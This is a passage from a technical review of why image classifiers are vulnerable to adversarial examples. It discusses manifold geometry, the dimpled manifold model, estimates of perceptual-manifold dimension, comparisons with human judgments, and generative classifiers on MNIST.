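Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. A support vector machine with a weak penalty on large weights uses low-variance directions to fit its last few training examples, and a strong penalty returns its boundary to the reference. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

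### The number of directions off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, put the emphasis on codimension, the number of dimensions of the whole space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. To withstand every perturbation of length ε, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The manifold may have few dimensions, but the tube has as many as pixel space. If $N$ training points lie on a manifold of dimension $k$ and volume $V$ in a space of dimension $d$, the balls of radius ε around them fill at most a fraction of the order of

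$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\epsilon^k N}{V}$$

of the tube. For a 26-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the first factor is about $10^{-35}$. Data that cover the manifold well can therefore leave almost all of the tube empty.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to distinguish two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The networks became steadily less robust as the dimension grew, even though the circles stayed the same. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly classified essentially all the adversarial examples built against the networks. Having many directions off the manifold makes fragility possible, but whether a classifier is fragile also depends on how it labels points that lie off the manifold.

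They also measured the direction of the perturbations. With codimensions of 1, 10, 100 and 500, the share within 10° of perpendicular to the circle was 88%, 97%, 96% and 93%. A random direction would fall in that range about 11%, 41%, 92% and more than 99.9% of the time, so only the results for codimensions 1 and 10 are far above chance. In codimension 1, the perpendicular direction leads to the other circle, so a good classifier would give the same result.

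### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that a deep network's decision boundary runs alongside the whole image manifold. They picture the manifold as a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with red and blue training points scattered over it. When they trained a network on data like this, its boundary was nearly horizontal, with shallow dimples that took it just below the red points and just above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls one might expect between the red and blue regions.

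According to the model, training has two phases. The boundary starts out in a random position. Wherever it passes above or below the sheet, points of one colour are on the wrong side, and correcting them pulls the boundary towards the sheet. Within a few passes through the data, the boundary lies close to the sheet. In the second, slower phase, called dimpling, it bends slightly around individual points until they are on the correct side. Steep gradients perpendicular to the sheet make this easier, because the output can then change a lot over a short distance and the boundary needs only gentle bends.

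Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases in two and three dimensions. For a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, since the average distance doesn't determine the boundary's shape. The distance was also small before training began, as the theorems about random networks would predict.

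The model explains why adversarial perturbations are small. If the output has to change by $m$ to flip the label and the gradient has length $g$, the boundary is about $m/g$ away, so a steep gradient puts it close. The model also explains how there can be an image labelled "guacamole" next to every photograph of a cat. The network labels vast regions on either side of the manifold "cat" or "guacamole", although nothing in them looks like either, and the attack only has to move the image into the right one. A network like this could classify every image on the manifold correctly and still have poor robustness to perturbations off it.

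Shamir and colleagues see their model as compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, with directions off the manifold serving as the non-robust features. They also use the model to explain why a network trained only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels can still classify ordinary images.

### Why perturbations look like noise

A perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole usually looks like static rather than something green and mushy. Shamir and colleagues argue that this is because the perturbation is perpendicular to the direction in which guacamole pictures lie. A typical perpendicular vector of length 1 is spread over all $n$ pixel values, with each entry around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, and has no visible pattern. The argument depends on the perturbation resembling a random choice among the perpendicular directions, since some of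 those directions do have a visible pattern.

Their comparison of norms suggests that the static also comes partly from the way the attack uses the gradient, not just from the gradient itself. An L-infinity attack usually moves every value by the same amount, so a background pixel that hardly affects the output changes as much as a pixel on the edge of the object, and the result looks like noise of uniform strength. An L2 attack keeps the proportions of the gradient, so its perturbations are concentrated on and around the object, especially along its edges.

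### Measurements on real images

To measure perpendicularity on real images, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. They changed each number in the code slightly, one at a time, and recorded how the decoded image changed. The resulting directions span an estimated tangent plane. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks.

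They then built adversarial perturbations with an L2 attack and divided the length of each one by the length of its projection onto the plane. The average ratio was 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet. At a ratio of 5.5, the perturbation is about 10° from perpendicular to the plane. Adding only the projected part to the image moved the network's scores towards the wrong class by 8%, 4% and 2% as much as the full perturbation did, respectively.

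A further experiment restricted the attack by projecting every step onto the plane. The restricted attack had to go 3.64 times as far as an unrestricted one on MNIST, 6.23 times as far on CIFAR-10 and 5.70 times as far on ImageNet. An attack restricted to directions off the plane had to go only 1% to 3% farther than the unrestricted one.

The on-manifold changes often make visual sense once amplified. To turn an 8 into a 2, the projected perturbation blackens parts of the two loops so that they open. To turn a 7 into a 9, the restricted attack adds part of a circle at the top. On CIFAR-10, a plane being changed into a ship gets blue over the grass or runway, and one being changed into a bird gets shorter wings and a coloured head. On ImageNet, a small object in a shark's jaws turns orange, like a goldfish, although in images of this size the change is too faint to see without amplification.

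These pictures suggest that the network has learned something about what distinguishes the classes, even if ordinary attacks make little use of it. They are selected examples, though, and the decoder can produce any change within the plane. Projecting random vectors onto the plane would show how much the decoder contributes to making the changes look meaningful. The decoder alone would probably not explain the blue runway, which fits the target class.

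### Comparison with a random direction

These ratios should also be compared with chance. For a random vector in $n$ dimensions and a plane of dimension $k$, the expected ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$, which Shamir and colleagues give as 7, 4.89 and 6.48 for their three datasets. The adversarial perturbation is more perpendicular to the plane than a random vector only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it lies much closer to the plane than a random vector would, which they suggest may be because a linear classifier can already handle those digits well. They also note that any ratio above $\sqrt{2}$ means an angle of more than 45° from the plane, but nearly every random vector would also exceed that ratio.

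The other two measurements add less than they seem to. Shamir and colleagues say that a classifier is almost linear very close to an image. If it were exactly linear, the L2 attack would follow the gradient, and the length ratio $R$ would determine both measurements. The on-manifold part would produce $1/R^2$ of the effect, and an attack restricted to the plane would have to go $R$ times as far. This predicts shares of 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%, and distances of 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5 times the original, all close to what they measured. The table compares their measurements with the values a linear classifier would give for a random plane of the same dimension.

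| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio, measured | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Length ratio, random plane | 7 | 4.90 | 6.48 |
| On-manifold share of the effect, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| On-manifold share of the effect, random plane | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Relative distance of on-manifold attack, measured | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Relative distance of on-manifold attack, random plane | 7 | 4.90 | 6.48 |

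On-manifold attacks move images farther, which is mostly what one would expect from removing more than 95% of the attacker's directions. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) studies attacks confined to subspaces much smaller than the image space. It starts from the observation that such attacks can succeed with surprisingly few queries to the model.

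Comparing single directions instead of whole subspaces gives a different result. In the linear approximation, the MNIST network was about twice as sensitive to an average direction in the plane as to an average direction off it. The ImageNet network was about 1.2 times as sensitive, and the CIFAR-10 network about 0.9 times. Except on MNIST, the networks' gradients seem to be oriented almost independently of the estimated manifold. This is still evidence against off-manifold robustness, but it doesn't show the much greater sensitivity to perpendicular directions that the dimpled manifold model describes.

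*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximate on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both real and synthetic data. A higher success rate does not imply a smaller perturbation, since an attack through a generative model may change the pixels much more than an ordinary attack does. The result is still a reason not to treat all adversarial examples as off-manifold.

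### How good the estimated plane is

These comparisons depend on how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs images. In the appendix of Shamir and colleagues' paper, the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction is 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet. Their attack distances imply unrestricted perturbations of about 1.01, 0.30 and 0.15. The reconstruction error is about twice as long as the perturbation on MNIST, 26 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 260 times as long on ImageNet. If the decoder's surface were the true manifold, an ordinary photograph would be much further from it than from an altered copy that fools the network.

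The appendix also lists mean squared errors, which conflict with these distances because they would imply typical reconstruction distances of only about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. Even these smaller distances would exceed the perturbation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A distant plane can still have the right orientation, and the sensible-looking on-manifold changes suggest that at least some of the directions are right. But an autoencoder compresses images largely by discarding fine detail, and some of that detail, such as the texture of fur or grass, varies between real photographs. A perturbation that changed only such texture would count as off-manifold in these measurements even if it produced a natural image. Kindermans and Staats could settle the matter for their drawings of curves, but they describe it as open for natural images.

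Whether a perturbation is "off-manifold" also depends on how much noise one counts as part of the manifold, which a better autoencoder would not settle. A photograph records a scene plus sensor noise, and the camera then rounds every value to one of 256 levels. Rounding alone moves an image by about 0.06 at CIFAR-10 size and 0.44 at ImageNet size, and the latter is about three times the length of the ImageNet perturbations. At that scale, real photographs vary in every direction, so they do not lie on a thin surface. At a scale of 10 or 20, the same photographs may well lie close to one.

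Adversarial perturbations still differ from ordinary noise. Rounding error is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, so its standard deviation in any one direction chosen in advance is only about 0.001. A shift of 0.15 in that direction is more than 100 standard deviations. The perturbed image is no further from the scene than a real photograph might be, but a camera would almost never produce an error that large in that direction.

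### Theory for networks trained on a subspace

The steep gradients are easier to analyse if the manifold is flat. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose training data all lie in a linear subspace. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a vector of weights. Gradient descent changes this vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, which lie in the subspace, so the part of each vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training.

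These leftover weights produce a large gradient. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions, of which $\ell$ are off the subspace, and $a$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at the point $x$. With high probability, the off-subspace part of the gradient of the output $N$ satisfies

$$\|\Pi_\perp \nabla N(x)\| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

If half of the units are active and nearly all dimensions are off the subspace, this is about 0.5. The input typically has length around $\sqrt{d}$, while training effectively stops once the smallest correct output reaches a much lower value. For points with such outputs, a perturbation that is short compared with the input is therefore enough to flip the label. Melamed and colleagues prove this, and also that one direction works for every point in the subspace. Their proof requires many more off-subspace dimensions than hidden units. For CIFAR-10-sized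 inputs, this condition fails with as few as ten hidden units, though they regard this as a limitation of the proof technique.

In this account, the steep gradients are left over from before training, like the extra weights of classifier B, whereas in the dimpled manifold model they develop because they help training. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty that shrinks all weights, should then make the network more robust off the subspace. Melamed and colleagues confirmed this in small experiments, including one on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights moved the boundary further from the data in directions off the subspace but had almost no effect on attacks within it. The experiments also showed that a network can fit data of this kind without dimples. In a three-dimensional example, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the data, much like the vertical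 walls that Shamir and colleagues had contrasted with dimples.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the leftover weights matter only because training stops early. If training continued indefinitely, the other weights would keep growing and make the leftover ones negligible by comparison. They propose a cause that would persist however long training continued. In their model, the data form clusters, each with a small random offset that extends off the subspace, and noise is added to every point. The offsets influence the trained weights, so the network becomes sensitive to directions that carry none of the low-dimensional signal.

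They prove that as the gap between the two dimensions grows, the change per pixel needed for an off-manifold attack shrinks towards zero, while the L2 length of the perturbation levels off at a size comparable to an on-manifold attack. These are upper bounds, but they suggest that the gap better explains why the change to each pixel can be so small than why the two kinds of attack would differ in L2 length. The cluster offsets also help predict the labels of new data from the same clusters, so they seem to be non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

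Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of the gap between the number of pixel values and the intrinsic dimension of the images. They first added a plain grey border to MNIST digits, which adds dimensions but no information. Networks trained on the padded digits were easier to fool under both L2 and L-infinity budgets. In a second test, the researchers trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. From 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, the number of values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. Accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the networks became more vulnerable. This test is less convincing because it used a fixed L-infinity budget, which allows a perturbation with a larger L2 norm in a larger image.

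In simulations, they found that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights helped only slightly. This need not contradict Melamed and colleagues, whose data had no component off the subspace. Real images fall between these two cases. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%, so the remaining directions contain little variation, but enough for training to affect the weights there.

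### Tests that change the input or the gradient

Adding input directions that are known to be off the manifold avoids the need to estimate it. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) does this by adding auxiliary axes to a classifier's input. Steep loss gradients formed along these axes, and projecting them away restored robustness to the attacks. The paper attributes the model's high accuracy to these gradients, which supports Shamir and colleagues' claim that steep off-manifold gradients help training. Leftover starting weights alone would not explain such a benefit.

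In *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) projected data onto a known low-dimensional manifold and aligned a model's gradients with a chosen set of the main variations in the data. This made the model more robust to gradient-based attacks. The result is stronger evidence than a measured angle because they changed the alignment and robustness changed with it.

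Better estimates of the tangent plane are also becoming available for photographs. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to estimate tangent planes for photographs of faces, then fine-tunes face classifiers so that their gradients lie closer to those planes. The paper is about reconstructing training images from a classifier rather than adversarial examples, but the same planes could be used to repeat Shamir and colleagues' measurements. Storing the planes for about 2,700 photographs took roughly 30 gigabytes.

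## How large a set of images a classifier accepts as one class

Measurements around photographs show which small changes a classifier is sensitive to, but not how much of pixel space it assigns to each class. To test whether a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" matches the images people would call cats, researchers start from an arbitrary image and change it until the network confidently labels it "cat", regardless of how the result looks to people.

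### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran this search with an evolutionary algorithm. It altered images at random and kept any that scored higher for some class than every earlier image. In one version, each pixel changed independently, so the images looked like static. In the other, the algorithm altered a small formula that generated the whole image, which produced stripes and repeated shapes.

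Within 50 generations, an evolutionary search produced both static and patterned images that a network trained on MNIST labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, although people could not recognise them. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Many of them contained some features of their class, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish in the "starfish" image, or red stitching on white in the "baseball" image.

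Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the area that class's training examples occupy. Training only requires the classifier to separate the classes, so an image can lie deep inside the starfish region without resembling any starfish.

Retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra class did not make the digit network harder to fool, even after 15 rounds. For AlexNet, it lowered the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect a style of picture.

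Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that nobody trained these classifiers to tell objects from non-objects, so a confident label on an image of static is weaker evidence of where the boundary between cats and dogs lies.

### Sampling the perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how large these regions are. In symbols, the perceptual manifold of a class $c$, for images with $D$ pixel values, is

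$$M_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\} .$$

They started each sample from static, with every value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, reset any value that left this range to the nearest limit, and stopped once the probability passed the threshold. They collected up to a million samples this way and estimated the samples' dimension by two methods.

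The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. Adding a fourth direction with a variance of 0.01 would raise it only to 2.007. The ratio is therefore an approximate count of the directions in which the samples vary substantially. When the ratio is *n*, the *n* largest principal directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance, according to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025).

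The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension locally, from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. On a $d$-dimensional set, the probability that this ratio is below $\mu$ is $1-\mu^{-d}$, so the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,000. The method underestimates dimension when samples are scarce, and its estimates for the networks were still rising at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

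### The measured dimensions

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of a single class it was about 10, and the neighbour method gave about 24. A standard ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 76.52% accuracy, had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, gave similarly high dimensions for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. No photographs correspond to the random string, so its high dimension cannot come from a badly learned concept. It seems to be a general property of how the model responds to static.

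Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robust accuracy. Both dimension estimates fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce them. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. Robust ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend.

Most of the samples looked like noise, including those from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy. Its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. The ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest in the study. On ImageNet, samples from the classes with the lowest dimension showed recognisable textures and parts of objects.

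The figure of 10 for photographs conflicts with the participation ratio of 260 ± 30 that Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) reported for single CIFAR-10 classes in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* Their ratio would put the most robust networks level with photographs. But they also found that about 98 directions explain 90% of the variance in a class, which by the formula above limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121. This is inconsistent with their ratio of 260, so the estimate of 10 is more credible.

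### The exponential misalignment hypothesis

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network would confidently classify as "cat" exponentially many images that no person would call cats. A region that extends through nearly all of pixel space would also pass close to every image, including every photograph of a dog, which would explain adversarial examples. They conclude that a network cannot become robust unless the dimension of its perceptual manifolds falls towards that of human concepts.

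They illustrate the argument with a toy model in which a class is a filled, flat ellipsoid of dimension $d$ inside the $D$-dimensional cube. Its centre and the starting image are both random points in the cube. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference between the two points has variance 1/6. In each of the $D-d$ directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid, the starting image has to cover the whole difference, which adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the starting image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and it only has to cover whatever part of this exceeds the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$. The expected squared distance is therefore about

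$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2 .$$

With $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the first term is 509 and the second is at most 3. With $d = 3{,}060$, the first term is 2, and the second is zero if the radius is at least 22.6. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, the usual limit, has a squared length of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. So an attacker within that limit could reach the ellipsoid with $d = 3{,}060$ but not the one with $d = 20$.

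The measured distances follow the same trend. The average squared distance from static to the perceptual manifold was about 600 for the classes with the lowest dimension and fell towards zero for those with the highest. The match is only rough, because 600 is above the formula's maximum of $D/6 = 512$. The excess probably arises because gradient ascent doesn't necessarily find the nearest point and tends to push pixel values to their extremes.

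The toy result also depends as much on size as on dimension. If the 3,060-dimensional ellipsoid had a radius of 16, the expected squared distance would be 45 instead of 2, which is 15 times the attacker's limit. Real class regions can't be large flat ellipsoids like this, because two of them stretching across the cube would almost certainly intersect, and no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once. Fort and colleagues explain that two randomly placed flat subspaces generally intersect if their dimensions add up to at least $D$.

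A large distance from static to a confident region does not guarantee robustness either. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy misclassifies 29% of test images when attacked with perturbations whose squared length is at most 3. An attack succeeds once another class becomes the most probable, even if that class's probability is below 0.9.

### What the dimension estimates measure

Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold of these networks has dimension 3,072, whether the network is robust or ordinary. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an image has a probability of 0.95 for "cat", every image in some small ball around it has a probability above 0.9, and that ball extends in all 3,072 directions. A participation ratio of 250 therefore describes how the samples are spread, which depends on how the researchers collected them.

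For ordinary networks, the spread is almost exactly that of the static they started from. Chun and colleagues show that for $P$ samples with $Q$ measured values each, the measured ratio approximately follows

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the ratio one would find with unlimited samples and values. Pure static has no limit on $\gamma$, so the last term disappears. A million samples of static would then score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size. The measured values were about 3,060 and over 130,000.

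Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues agree with this. Samples from ordinary networks have variances that cluster around 0.1 in all directions, close to the 1/12 ≈ 0.083 of uniform static. The samples also have about the same strength at all spatial frequencies, as white noise does, whereas natural images have most of their strength in coarse patterns.

This is probably because an ordinary network needs only a very small change to an image of static to assign it to any class. The distance measurements already show this about the network, and the dimension estimate adds little. The comparison with static also undermines one detail of the toy calculation. About nine of the 12 dimensions missing from 3,072 are missing only because the sample is finite.

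For robust networks, the same procedure could produce part of the correlation with robustness. Suppose a network is so insensitive to small changes that each walk has to add a strong pattern to the static, and that these patterns vary along only ten directions, with a total variance of 64. The static has a total variance of 256, so the samples would still be four-fifths static. Their participation ratio would nevertheless be

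$$\frac{(256+64)^2}{3062 \times (1/12)^2 + 10 \times (1/12+6.4)^2} \approx 232 ,$$

close to the value for the most robust networks. Longer walks can thus reduce the measured dimension from over 3,000 to about 230 with no change in the true dimension of the region. They also increase the measured distance, because both numbers come from the same walks. The correlation between dimension and distance is therefore not a fully independent test of the hypothesis.

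The lower ratios in robust networks mean that walks to the same class tend to add similar patterns. If every walk added a different random pattern, the ratio would stay close to 3,072 however long the walks were. The few recognisable animals show that some of the patterns make sense to people.

In checking their results, Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratios of the CIFAR-10 networks levelled off as the sample approached a million images, but those of the standard ResNet-50 did not. They also found that, for the class "truck", distances measured from photographs correlated strongly with distances measured from static and were slightly shorter. This suggests that the distance results do not depend on starting from static, but it doesn't show whether the dimension results do. In the extreme case where every walk started from the same grey square, plain gradient ascent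 would produce the same image every time, so the samples would have no spread.

The checks also do not measure volume, which is what "exponentially many" images refers to. A full-dimensional region can be tiny, or consist of thin threads that pass close to every image. Because of concentration of measure, 99% of the points in the cube lie within a distance of 2.8 of any set that fills even a millionth of it. One could estimate the volume of larger regions by generating random static and counting how often the network assigns it to a class with high confidence. The low scores that Nguyen and colleagues found for static on AlexNet suggest that, for many classes, images accepted with high confidence are rare.

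Classifier A, from the toy world of grey pictures, is also a counterexample to the strict claim that robustness requires a low dimension. If it is confident on its own pictures, static from its "bright" region has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072, but no perturbation within 8/255 per value changes its label on any of those pictures. Dimension therefore can't determine robustness by itself, though it may still matter for networks trained on photographs.

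### Photographs and the images people accept

The figure of 10 dimensions describes photographs, not the set of images people would accept as cats. People also recognise cats in noisy images, sketches and pictures with parts missing. If they accept every image that differs from a cat photograph by at most 8/255 in each value, which is the assumption behind robust accuracy, then the set they accept contains a small 3,072-dimensional cube around every cat photograph and has as many dimensions as the network's set.

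The estimates for people would also depend on how one sampled the set. People would easily see the cat in ImageNet-sized pictures where it fills a ninth of the area, about 75 × 75 pixels, and full-strength static fills the rest. If the cat photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and vary as much per pixel value as the static, the ratio for the whole pictures is about 1,600. The neighbour method has a similar weakness, since Chun and colleagues describe it as often highly sensitive to noise.

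The mismatch is real, although comparing 3,060 with 10 exaggerates it. A large difference would probably remain in a fairer comparison. If CIFAR-10 cat photographs with a ratio of 10 are mixed with static of equal variance, the ratio rises only to about 40. To reach 3,000, the static would need more than 100 times the variance of the photographs, which would make the cats practically invisible. Ordinary networks, unlike people, assign confident labels to such images.

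### Other ways to measure the regions

Fort and colleagues had started from a training photograph outside the target class rather than from static. They placed a random flat subspace through the photograph and searched it for an image with a high probability of the target class. The fewer dimensions the subspace needs, the larger the target region must be, as seen from the photograph. If a subspace of dimension $d^*$ is just enough to reach a probability of 50%, they estimate the region's dimension as $3{,}072 - d^*$.

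For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension was over 3,000 for every class, so a random subspace of fewer than 72 dimensions was enough to reach the class. This makes it unlikely that starting from static explains the whole result for ordinary networks. The method records only whether the search reaches the class, not how far it has to move, so a high value does not show that the class is within an attacker's budget.

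In these experiments, among networks of different widths, those with higher-dimensional regions were *more* robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. More training data increased the dimension, and training on random labels reduced it. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduced the dimension while improving accuracy.

This result does not directly contradict the later study, because robustness to random corruption differs from robustness to attack, and the two papers measure dimension differently. But it means that a lower dimension does not always indicate a better classifier. Adversarial training may reduce the spread of the samples for reasons that do not apply to other improvements.

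In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found the shortest perturbation that changed each image's label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each added direction, and it usually stayed small in directions between the ones they found. In the ordinary network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away and flatter, and the perturbations became noticeable at around the twentieth direction.

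These results fit the idea that other classes occupy substantial regions near each photograph, not just isolated points. But they cover only 50 of 3,072 directions, and the boundary marks a change of label rather than a probability above 0.9. Paiton and colleagues also counted the different classes that the perturbations led to, and in most cases found more of them near an image after adversarial training than before. This would be unexpected if every class were already close to every image in ordinary networks. The other classes could still be only slightly farther away, though, because the search was for the nearest wrong label and not for each class in turn.

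### Disagreements over images people can classify

A more direct test of the third sense of learning the manifold compares people and networks on images that people can classify. Reznik and colleagues ran this comparison with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They searched for inputs that made BigGAN, an image generator, produce pictures that one classifier confidently assigned to one class and a second classifier to another. Using the generator kept the pictures from turning into static. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures.

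The four classifiers matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten participants classified the same way, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The average is about 50% by design, because each picture compares two classifiers and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But the design did not force all four classifiers to score about the same. If one had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have agreed with most of the human choices on its pictures. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier whose predictions matched people's choices scored at least 85%.

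Classifiers that were not used to generate the images give a fairer measure of the overall mismatch with human judgment. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement is therefore specific to the attacked network, but a gap of 14 percentage points remains for networks that were not attacked.

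Among these 17 networks, robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with agreement with people. Salvatore and colleagues had found recognisable samples only in their more robust networks, but their comparison included networks with no robustness. Reznik and colleagues chose theirs from the top of a robustness ranking. Adversarial training may bring a network's class regions closer to people's at first, and further gains in robust accuracy may then make little difference. Reznik and colleagues suggest that a gap remains because adversarial training constrains a network's labels only within a small distance of natural images, and their generated pictures can lie well beyond that distance.

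## Classifiers built on models of the image distribution

If adversarial examples exist because ordinary classifiers do not learn where the images of each class lie, a classifier built from a model of the image distribution should resist them. Researchers have tested this prediction with several kinds of generative model, which learn the distribution well enough to produce new images.

### One model for each class

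A generative classifier estimates $p(x \mid y)$, the probability density of image $x$ among images of class $y$, and converts these estimates into class probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)} .$$

If all classes are equally common, it chooses the class whose model gives the image the highest density.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate autoencoder for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, their program tries 8,000 random codes per class and improves the best one by gradient descent. The score for a class depends on how closely its best decoded digit matches the image, with a penalty for unusual codes.

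This design limits what a small perturbation can do. Let $d_c$ be the distance from the image to the nearest digit that the decoder for class $c$ can draw. A perturbation of L2 length ε changes each of these distances by at most ε. Leaving aside the penalty, the correct label $y$ is therefore safe as long as

$$\epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\min_{c \neq y} d_c - d_y\Big) .$$

The generative classifier kept 80% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 8% for an ordinary network. All three were about 99% accurate on clean digits. The perturbations that fooled the generative classifier often produced digits that looked halfway between two classes.

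Schott and colleagues also started from random static and followed the gradient towards a high probability for a chosen digit. The other two networks gave confident labels to unrecognisable images, but the generative classifier did not. A constant added to every class's score ensures this by evening out the probabilities when no class fits. The same change did not help ordinary networks.

The classifier's accuracy fell to 8% under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. A perturbation within that budget can have an L2 length of up to 8.4, far more than the distances between classes allow the classifier to tolerate. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification raised its accuracy to 77%, but an ordinary network with the same rounding reached 64%, so most of the gain did not require a generative model.

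### Why photographs are harder

A preliminary version of the same classifier correctly classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) reported that robustness did carry over to CIFAR-10, but Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that this test used only two classes.

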